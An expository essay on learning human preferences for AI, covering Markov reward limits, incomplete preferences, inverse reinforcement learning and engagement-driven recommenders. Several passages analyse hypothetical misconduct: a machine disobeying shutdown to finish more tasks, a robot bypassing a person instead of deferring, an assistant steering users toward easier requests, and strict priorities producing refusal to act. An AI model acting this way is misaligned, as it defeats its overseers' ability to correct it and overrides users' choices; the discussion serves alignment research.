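Even a complete and stable ranking may not fit a sum of rewards, as the example of the promise made on Monday showed. The usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a host wants to serve red wine at one dinner and white at the other, and does not mind which comes first. Let F and S be the rewards for Friday and Saturday, with a subscript for the wine. The two plans the host likes earn

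F_red + S_white and F_white + S_red

The two plans the host dislikes earn

F_red + S_red and F_white + S_white

Whatever rewards are chosen, the two pairs have the same total reward, so the plans in the first pair cannot both score higher than the plans in the second.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task in which a machine must take one of two actions in one state and the other action in a second state, and either assignment is acceptable. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Markov rewards also cannot express the instruction to always move in the same direction across a grid if the state records only the machine's position. When the researchers drew tasks at random in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, Markov rewards could almost never express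 all of them.

As with the promise, the solution is to keep a record of the past. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes keeping it in a reward machine, which has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them when certain events happen. The dinners need three states: no wine yet, red on Friday and white on Friday. If the memory state is "red on Friday", white on Saturday earns 1 and red earns 0. As *DeepDFA* (2026) explains, the reward is Markov again once the learning system tracks the memory state along with the state of the world.

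Temporal logic does something similar with formulas built from words such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a formula can require that whenever someone makes a promise, they eventually keep it.

Both repairs require designers to know which events matter, so they do not solve the problem of a missing feature. A reward machine also has finite memory, so it could not check that someone returns exactly as many favours as they receive if the number of favours has no limit.

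Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify other preferences that Markov rewards usually cannot capture. If a person has several objectives, a single reward can rank policies correctly only when the person combines the objectives as a weighted sum. It cannot normally rank policies by their worst result on any objective. It also cannot express most kinds of caution. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A utility function can represent this preference, for instance by taking the square root of the total, which gives 2.24 for the certain option and 1.66 for the gamble. There is no general way to apply such a function to the total when rewards are simply added up over steps. Markov rewards also usually cannot capture the instruction to always be able to return to the start, which concerns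 what the machine could do as well as what it does.

The same paper shows that for any fixed rule that picks one action in each state, some ordinary Markov reward makes that rule optimal. A designer who cared only about the best behaviour would therefore have little to worry about. But training rarely finds the best behaviour in a complex setting, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect behaviours that training might produce.

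### The reasons behind a ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if a utility function ranked every option correctly. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, which an assistant may need when circumstances change.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, and vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 2%. The vaccination is then worth

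(−100 × 0.02) − (−100 × 0.10) = 8

If a user turns out to be immune already, the vaccination is worth nothing to her. An assistant that has stored only a value of 8 for vaccination would still book the appointment.

This example counts against a flat list of scores more than against utility itself. An assistant that knew how much Miriam minds flu, and how vaccination affects her risk, could work out the new value. De Font-Reaulx proposes this kind of structure and still uses a single scale. He cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain compares options in a common currency of subjective value.

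Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always compare different values on a single scale. They describe decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as helpfulness or beauty, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and finally decides. The weighing can fail, leaving some options unranked. Even when it succeeds, a single score does not record what the person traded away or why. The concepts also involve more than measurable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, an assistant has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

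Still, a single number is more practical than a complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures, which would be enormous and would not help with a future missing from the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, but describe them as approximate at best. They also think that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other within a narrow task.

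In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) present a system that learns a separate reward for each value, then combines them using weights learned for each person. They tested it on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's. The weighted sum assumes that values can always be traded off against each other at some rate, but because the system keeps the rewards separate, a user can see which value a recommendation sacrifices.

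A single score seems a reasonable approximation of a person's preferences between routes, where the stakes are modest and people trade time against comfort every day. It is a poor one for choosing between a country with more democracy and a country with more material security. Scores that put one country slightly ahead would look the same as a near tie between two routes, so an assistant that saw only the scores could not tell that the person faced a hard choice.

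### Do safe assistants need incomplete preferences?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that ignoring gaps in preferences is a safety problem as well as a loss of detail. In standard preference training, a rater who cannot rank two answers must pick one anyway. Suppose a person with the two job offers reweighs meaning and pay each time they choose, and the weight on meaning averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They prefer A-plus to B whenever that weight exceeds 4/9, which happens about 71% of the time. Their choices look erratic only because they had to choose without a settled preference.

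A robot that assumes one utility function will treat the other 29% as mistakes. At the average weight, A-plus is worth 6 and B is worth 5.5. If the robot is certain of these values, it bypasses the person, because accepting A-plus on their behalf yields 6 and deferring yields about 5.86. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the robot has no uncertainty and the person answers forced questions in this way. They conclude that people must be able to report that two options are incomparable.

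The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title. The proof concerns a robot with no uncertainty, which Russell's second principle rules out. Suppose the robot estimates that A-plus is better than B by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2, and expects the same apparent noise from the person. Compared with keeping B, accepting A-plus is worth 0.5 on average and deferring is worth about 1.0, so the robot defers. Forced choices weaken its reason to defer but do not always remove it.

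Even when the mathematics allows for gaps in a person's preferences, a robot may not defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, with several utility functions, no alternative dominates deferring to a rational person, meaning that no alternative is better on every function. But deferring may not dominate the alternatives either. If the person already has job B and cannot rank job A-plus above it, deferring leaves them with B, while acting gives them A-plus. Neither job is better on both meaning and pay, so the robot may defer or act. To keep it from acting, designers must add a rule that it does nothing when it faces a gap.

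Gaps in the machine's own preferences might also be useful. Suppose an assistant scores 9 for each easy request and 4 for each hard one. If it tries to maximise its total, it gains by persuading people to ask for easier things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on work by Thornley, suggest that an assistant should rank its possible behaviours only among futures that contain the same sequence of requests. It would then have no preference for futures with easier requests. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

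The other half of Benavoli and colleagues' paper concerns machines that resist shutdown. A machine that earns a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction will disobey if that lets it finish 101 more tasks worth 1 each. They propose a lexicographic utility, which compares obedience first and considers the value of tasks only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom, because no amount of useful work can make up for disobedience. However, their analysis shows that the lexicographic utility is unnecessary when the value at stake in the tasks has a limit, because a large enough finite bonus then works.

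The bonus also has to depend on what the person has asked for, since a machine that always preferred shutdown would try to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related argument against earlier impossibility results, which is that a theorem about what a machine prefers before anyone has given an order does not settle what the machine will do afterwards, especially if it cares about respecting human preferences.

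Strict priorities can make a machine too cautious when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear. But a machine that understands the instruction can still be unsure whether an ordinary action will slightly raise its chance of missing a shutdown instruction. If obeying shutdown had strict priority, the machine would give up any amount of useful work to avoid that risk.

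## Can preferences be inferred from behaviour?

Under Russell's third principle, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. To learn from behaviour, a machine needs an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. Economists have traditionally assumed that people choose what they prefer, and machine learning researchers usually assume that people do so with random errors. Neither assumption fits real people well. Better ones are hard to find, because a record of someone's actions does not show which were mistakes.

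### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s. In this theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. Economists can apply the theory without asking about the shopper's feelings. They can also test it by checking whether someone who buys X when they can afford Y buys Y on another day when they can afford X, which would violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

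Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for £10. They could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for £8. The next week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears, again for £10, when 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost £8. The first purchase reveals a preference for 2 apples and 4 pears over 4 apples and 2 pears, and the second reveals the reverse. Indifference between the bundles does not explain this, because each week the shopper could have bought the other bundle and spent the remaining £2 on more fruit.

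The shopper's tastes may have changed, or they may have made a mistake. They also bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, so perhaps they took a high price as a sign of quality. In that case their preference for good fruit is stable, and their choices seem contradictory only because the theory describes the bundles as apples and pears. We cannot tell from two receipts which explanation is right.

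Consistent choices can mislead too. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If he misreads the label every week, his choices never violate the axiom, and the theory wrongly implies that he wants anchovies.

### Random errors

The Boltzmann model allows people to make mistakes. It gives the probability that a person chooses option *c* as

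P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′))

where U(c) is the option's expected utility, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. The formula that developers use to fit reward models in RLHF is the case with two options and β = 1.

With two options, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on β multiplied by the gap in utility. A gap of 1 with β = 2 and a gap of 2 with β = 1 both give an 88% chance of choosing it. This ambiguity is harmless if β never changes, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But suppose someone makes one kind of choice at leisure, with β = 2, and another in a hurry, with β = 1, and picks the better option 88% of the time in both. A machine that assumes a single β will infer that the two choices matter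 equally to them, when the hurried one matters twice as much. Similarly, someone who picks each of two options half the time may be indifferent or not paying attention.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several reasons for the model's popularity. One is that it satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. People do not always choose this way. Suppose a commuter takes a taxi and a red bus equally often, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The model predicts that the commuter will now use each a third of the time. A real commuter would probably still take the taxi about half the time.

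A more serious problem is that biases, unlike random errors, do not average out over many choices. Suppose someone wants to cook at home but orders a takeaway on 90 evenings out of 100, because they are tired and the app is on their phone. With β = 1, the model infers that a takeaway is worth 2.2 more to them than cooking. Another hundred evenings like these would increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Psychologists have documented many such biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a person's judgement, and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities.

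### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

A machine might try to learn a person's errors and preferences together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this fails without further assumptions. The paper divides the explanation of behaviour into the person's reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) fits the person's actual policy, π, when p(R) = π.

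"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that the machine already knows the person's policy π, which specifies what they would do in every situation. More observation would therefore add nothing, yet every possible reward function still fits the person's behaviour. For any reward function *R*, there is a planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) that ignores its input and always produces π, and that planner paired with *R* explains everything the person does.

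Russell's example of a chess player who loses a game shows what this means in practice. Here are four explanations of the same moves.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks a few moves ahead and picks what seems best | Suggest stronger moves |
| To lose | Looks a few moves ahead and picks what seems worst for that aim | Suggest weaker moves |
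| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular |
| To make exactly these moves | Never makes a mistake | Suggest the same moves |

The explanation in the second row reverses both the aim and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the behaviour, then so do −*p* and −*R*, where −*p* is the planner that does for any reward function what *p* would do for its opposite.

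An assistant that cannot tell which explanation of a person's behaviour is right can do a lot of harm. This harm can be measured as regret, the difference between the best result the person could have had and the result they got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would give it at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose a machine must choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The worst possible regret is 2, when it chooses an action worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the machine tosses a coin, its expected regret is never more than 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

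Scientists usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate π by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The habit explanation is almost as simple as π, since it consists of π and an instruction to ignore the reward. The explanation in which the player never errs is also almost as simple, because its reward function gives 1 for whatever action π selects and 0 for everything else. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the sensible one.

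Suppose π takes 1,000 bits to write down, the habit explanation 1,010, the sensible explanation 1,100 and its reverse 1,102. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability. The habit explanation therefore starts 2⁹⁰ times more probable than the sensible one, and no observation can change these odds, because both predict the same behaviour. The sensible explanation is only 4 times more probable than its reverse, and using a different programming language could make the reverse more probable.

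Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the habit. They argue that an account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the participants' preferences would have to specify the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as an error. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that no reasonable language would do this, but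 there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

Designers can plausibly assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the player who is trying to lose, but not the player who never errs and wanted every apparent blunder. To exclude that player, designers must also assume that people care more about results, such as winning, than about individual moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because observation cannot establish them. People must rely on some of them too, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. The theorem therefore leaves open whether machines can learn preferences once somebody supplies some of these assumptions.

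Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If someone could see that she was counting cards and paying no attention to Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more likely. Nobody can yet read a human brain the way an observer could read a computer program's code, and even with code, the observer would have to trust that a variable named "probability of winning" means what its name suggests.

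### How much does a small error in the model matter?

If designers must supply a model of human error, it will be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that in the worst case a nearly correct model does not give a nearly correct reward function. They score the difference between two reward functions from 0, when the two rank every policy identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions chosen at random usually score about 0.5.

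If a machine assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, γ, then provably no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.90 per step, while the person's true figure is 0.91. Take any reward function and add two terms, a bonus of 900 for entering town and a penalty of 1,000 on the following step, when the person leaves. At 0.90, the penalty is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the terms cancel and have no effect on behaviour. The machine therefore has no reason to leave them out. At 0.91, the penalty is worth 910, so each visit to town appears to leave the person 10 worse off. With terms a thousand times larger, the apparent loss would be 10,000.

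The same limit applies if the machine's model of how actions change the world is slightly wrong. Using the wrong β does not matter under this measure, as long as the person has a single β, because it only rescales the reward function.

A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself. In the Boltzmann model, and any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, two people can behave almost identically and have nearly opposite preferences. With β = 1, someone who gets 0.02 more utility from tea than from coffee chooses tea 50.5% of the time, and someone who gets 0.02 more from coffee chooses tea 49.5% of the time. Confusing these two people would seem to do little harm because both are close to indifferent, but the same mistake could do serious harm to someone with strong preferences and a very low β, who would behave in the same way.

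Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a similar warning but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in a model of human behaviour by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They prove that when actions vary continuously, a model can be as close as one likes to the truth in every situation and still lead to a squared error in the reward of more than half the maximum. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the machine infers from a single choice of 1 that the person likes high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers but hugely overvalues a tiny range around 1. The machine's model is almost perfect because this range is so narrow, but the one observed choice falls inside it.

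Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the machine happens to see. They prove a better result for models that meet a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

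where D is the model's average divergence from the person's real behaviour and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. If *c* is 4 and D is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 or less. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues also show that, for short-sighted people, D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate because the two papers make different assumptions about rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function best explains the data. In their experiments, the machine has to find only a single number, so the reward function cannot include the extra terms about visiting town. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and object that several usually fit real behaviour equally well. They accept that restricting the possible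 reward functions could avoid some of their results, provided that the restriction does not exclude what the person really wants.

The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. For a problem with five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula only guarantees that D is at most about 167, whereas 0.02 was a useful value in the example above. Small errors in the discount factor might still do little harm, but this theorem does not show that for patient people.

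The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards. They also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm then inferred the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate the players. Its estimate steadily improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards the way they really played. This is good evidence that better models help when only one number is unknown, but what someone wants from life is much harder to infer than the position of a landing pad.

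Ignoring people's biases can lead a machine to misjudge their preferences. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), accuracy varied between biases when the machine modelled them correctly, but it fell far more when the machine wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead, and went to a nearby reward because a larger one was out of sight. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implied that the nearby reward could not be much worse. The paper also found that irrationality sometimes makes preferences easier to infer, if the machine models it correctly. A perfectly rational person always chooses the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A person who makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1 chooses it 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when the gap is 3, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals how much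 they care.

### Better models of people

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers can reduce these errors by adding known biases to the model by hand or by having the machine learn from data how people err. Adding them by hand leaves out any bias that psychologists have not yet discovered. Learning the biases avoids this, but faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from people's behaviour across similar tasks. Hong and colleagues summarise the work as concluding that this is difficult without prior knowledge. The machine had to start by assuming that people are roughly rational, or practise on tasks where it already knew the reward.

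Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. Suppose someone could save £20 by comparing phone contracts for five hours, and values an hour at £10. Keeping their current contract is then reasonable. An assistant should conclude only that they did not expect the search to save them more than £50, not that they like their contract best. The same approach gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer.

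Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may solve the problem of unidentifiable preferences, since it limits which planners are plausible. It does exclude a player who carefully works out how to defeat their own aims, but only by assuming that people use their effort to get what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it is itself normative. Some ambiguity also remains, since the person with the phone contract may find comparisons tiring or may not care about £20. An assistant could find out which by doing the comparison itself and offering the result.

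Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, turn this idea into a formula for an assistant that suggests changes to a document or program. A user may reject a suggestion because it is bad, or because checking it is too much work. The probability that they accept is

1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [V − ρ × g(d)]))

where V is how much the change would improve the work for the user, *d* is the size of the change, g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check, ρ is how much this difficulty puts the user off, and κ plays the role of β. Let κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², and suppose that a change of size *d* is worth *d*. The user accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, but a change of size 4 only 2% of the time, even though it is worth four times as much. An assistant that ignored the work of checking would conclude that the user disliked large changes.

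An assistant that makes only suggestions likely to succeed will also learn slowly about ρ. In this example, the most informative change has a size of about 3, and the user accepts a change that large less than a fifth of the time. Zhu and colleagues tested a planner based on this model in simulations, where it did better than simpler methods when checking was the main obstacle. They have not shown that real users reject suggestions as the formula predicts.

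Other models estimate beliefs along with preferences. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 2% chance that Ben likes anchovies. People who like them pick up a can of anchovies 95% of the time, and people who want tuna pick it up by mistake 5% of the time. After seeing Ben take the can, the assistant should raise the probability that he likes anchovies to 28%, so a mistake is still more likely. If he takes the same kind of can a week later, and the chance of a mistake is unchanged, the probability rises to 88%. It should rise further if he has eaten the first can, because he would then know what was in it. These results depend heavily on the assistant's starting figures, but those are ordinary facts about people and labels that it could check.

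People's plans also make their preferences harder to infer. Suppose someone walking to the station buys lunch at a café on the way, although there is a better one on a side street. A model that treats each turn as a separate choice will infer that they prefer the worse café. A hierarchical model assumes that they first chose the route and then compared only the cafés along it. Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan (2018), cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, add this kind of planning to reward inference. This deals with the problem Russell raised about people committing to an essay before they choose the words, but the machine still has to work out which commitments a person has made.

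Even a perfect reading of someone's behaviour would miss most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. Other people can still predict this preference because they know he values his health, which a scorpion would threaten. He proposes that machines should likewise infer preferences from other preferences. This would let a machine learn more from limited evidence, but any mistakes about basic preferences would carry over to the preferences it infers from them.

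In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed another source of evidence: the state in which people have left the world. Suppose a robot enters a home and finds an intact vase on the floor, in the shortest path to the door. An owner indifferent to the vase would have had an 80% chance of breaking it within a year, and one who cared about it a 5% chance. Finding it intact therefore raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the owner cares about it from, say, 50% to about 83%, even if the robot has never seen the owner.

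The state of the world is itself a product of behaviour, so inferring preferences from it requires the same kind of assumptions. A polluted river does not show that the people living beside it wanted pollution. They may have lacked the money to clean it, or each may have been waiting for the others to act. This kind of evidence seems most reliable for things that stay in good condition only because somebody takes care of them.

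### Is predicting people enough?

Machine learning may soon predict what people do very accurately. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur (2025), on people's choices in psychology experiments to predict what a participant will do next. Accurate prediction would not by itself reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes a machine that predicts behaviour perfectly, and all four explanations of the chess player still fit its predictions. Even a perfect model that predicts the player's losing move would not show whether an assistant should warn against it.

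Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video service to show how far prediction and benefit can come apart. Each video has some features that match a user's preferences, such as its story, and others that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

exp(−a − b)

where *a* measures how badly the video fits the user's preferences and *b* how badly it fits their weaknesses. The value to the user is 10 − 100*a*, with 0 for doing something else instead. Suppose one video has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.6, and another has *a* = 0.13 and *b* = 0.1. The user would finish the first 52% of the time and gain 5 from it. They would finish the second 79% of the time and lose 3. A service that wants people to finish videos will choose the second.

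In a simulation of 150 users, one system had complete information about their behaviour and chose videos they would finish. Users finished about 77% of them but were left worse off by about 2.4 on average. A second system had the same information but chose the video each user would most prefer. Users finished only 46% of its videos but gained about 3. The simulation shows that better prediction need not lead to better service, but it cannot show how often real services leave users worse off in this way, because its designers chose the formulas.

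Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn preferences directly instead of first learning people's biases and then inferring preferences from behaviour. That advice is hard to follow when behaviour is the main evidence, because a machine needs some account of people's errors to interpret their behaviour. Learning from what people say would require an account of how they misreport their preferences.

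Models like Centaur could still help to supply that account. In many laboratory tasks, participants earn points or money, so the experimenter has a good idea of their goal. Comparing their choices with the best ones shows how people fall short, and a machine could use this to interpret choices when it does not know the goal. The method assumes that participants want the points. A student who rushes through the last fifty questions may be making errors, or may care more about going home than about the bonus.

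## Should a machine follow people's choices, their considered judgement or something else?

Suppose someone opens a video app before bed, planning to watch for ten minutes, scrolls for an hour and regrets it the next morning. If the app treats every video they finished as a request for more, it will recommend more of the same, but if it follows what they say in the morning, it will act against what they chose the night before. Even a machine that could separate people's mistakes from their preferences would need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about where that standard should come from.

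### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such an app to a party host who notices an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest who emptied the bowl may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will move it somewhere else. The host could refill a bowl of salad without worrying about this.

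Their model splits a person into two decision-makers, which they call system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead about the whole session. Each item is worth *v* to system 2 on average, and uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But with probability *p* an item appeals to system 1, and then the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". If the person uses the app at all, then

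expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the items they watched after they'd had enough. Suppose *v* is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the person's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
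| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as the person will put up with | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Session length doubles in both the second and third rows, but the benefit doubles in one and halves in the other, so an app that measures only session length can't distinguish them. In the last row, the session is as long as moreishness can make it and the person gains nothing. If the content became any more moreish, opening the app would leave the person worse off on average, so system 2 would choose to quit altogether. As moreishness increased, the app's designers would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

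Moreishness can also come with real enjoyment. If *v* is 3 + *p* in the same example, the benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, an app that maximises engagement will also come close to maximising benefit.

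The app in this model is designed only to benefit its users, not to earn advertising revenue. It fails because it uses the time they spend to measure how much they gain, so better incentives alone would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after their sessions. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

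### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking, which predicts engagement, would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets in one random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

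Overall, participants rated the tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it picked lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so people were spending more time with a selection whose political content they said they liked less.

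The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets the ranking selected.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person liked most out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this bias, but the researchers had added that goal themselves.

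The simulation was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. More broadly, economists have reason to distrust this kind of evidence because what people say often fails to predict what they do, and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Still, the study makes it hard to treat engagement as a neutral measure of what people want to see, at least in politics.

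*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests how such a gap could widen. On X (formerly Twitter), Democrats often reply to posts that clash with their values in order to argue with them. The ranking algorithm learns from these replies and shows them more similar posts. The data fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it with an experiment.

### What it takes to steer the system

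People who know what they want could try to teach the system by ignoring whatever tempts them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to think for this to be worthwhile.

In one of Shirali's examples, someone puts on music while working. They want calm music, but they are also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. Their system 2 decides whether to play what the service recommends, and their system 1 decides how long they keep listening. The service earns more from the singer because people listen to those songs for longer. Suppose a recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to the listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. In the hardest case, so many other users want the singer that the service will keep recommending those songs until this listener refuses one. Refusing earns nothing now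 but 10 from every later recommendation, while giving in earns 8 each time. Refusing is better only if the listener's horizon, roughly the number of recommendations they think ahead, is more than

10 / (10 − 8) = 5

A listener with a shorter horizon will play the singer's songs every time, and the service will carry on recommending them.

Shirali finds that a small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it reduces the listener's payoff by 1, and calm music holds them for half as long as the singer does. They can then play the singer's songs just under half the time and press the button whenever the service recommends one. Their payoff while the service is learning is then about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon they need falls to 3.5.

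These results are purely theoretical and rely on the assumptions that listeners know how much each kind of music is worth to them and that the service can work out their strategy. Within the model, though, the people who think least far ahead get the worst service, and their behaviour is also the weakest evidence of what is good for them.

### Four possible targets

If what people do is a poor guide to what benefits them, designers could give a machine a different target. Suppose the person with the video app said at breakfast that they wanted to stop watching at ten that night, but at eleven they tapped on another video.

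| What the app aims at | What it might do at eleven |
|---|---|
| Their actual choices | Play the video and recommend similar ones tomorrow |
| Their choices, corrected for error | Ignore choices they made while tired, and turn off autoplay |
| What they would want if informed and reflective | Predict whether that wiser person would want them to sleep or to watch |
| The standards of a role, such as a good assistant | Remind them of their plan and let them decide |

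The best argument for following actual choices is that nobody else has to judge which of a person's wants deserve respect. People also have to give something up when they choose, but not when they only state a preference. Someone who says they want documentaries but always watches comedies may like comedies and want to sound serious.

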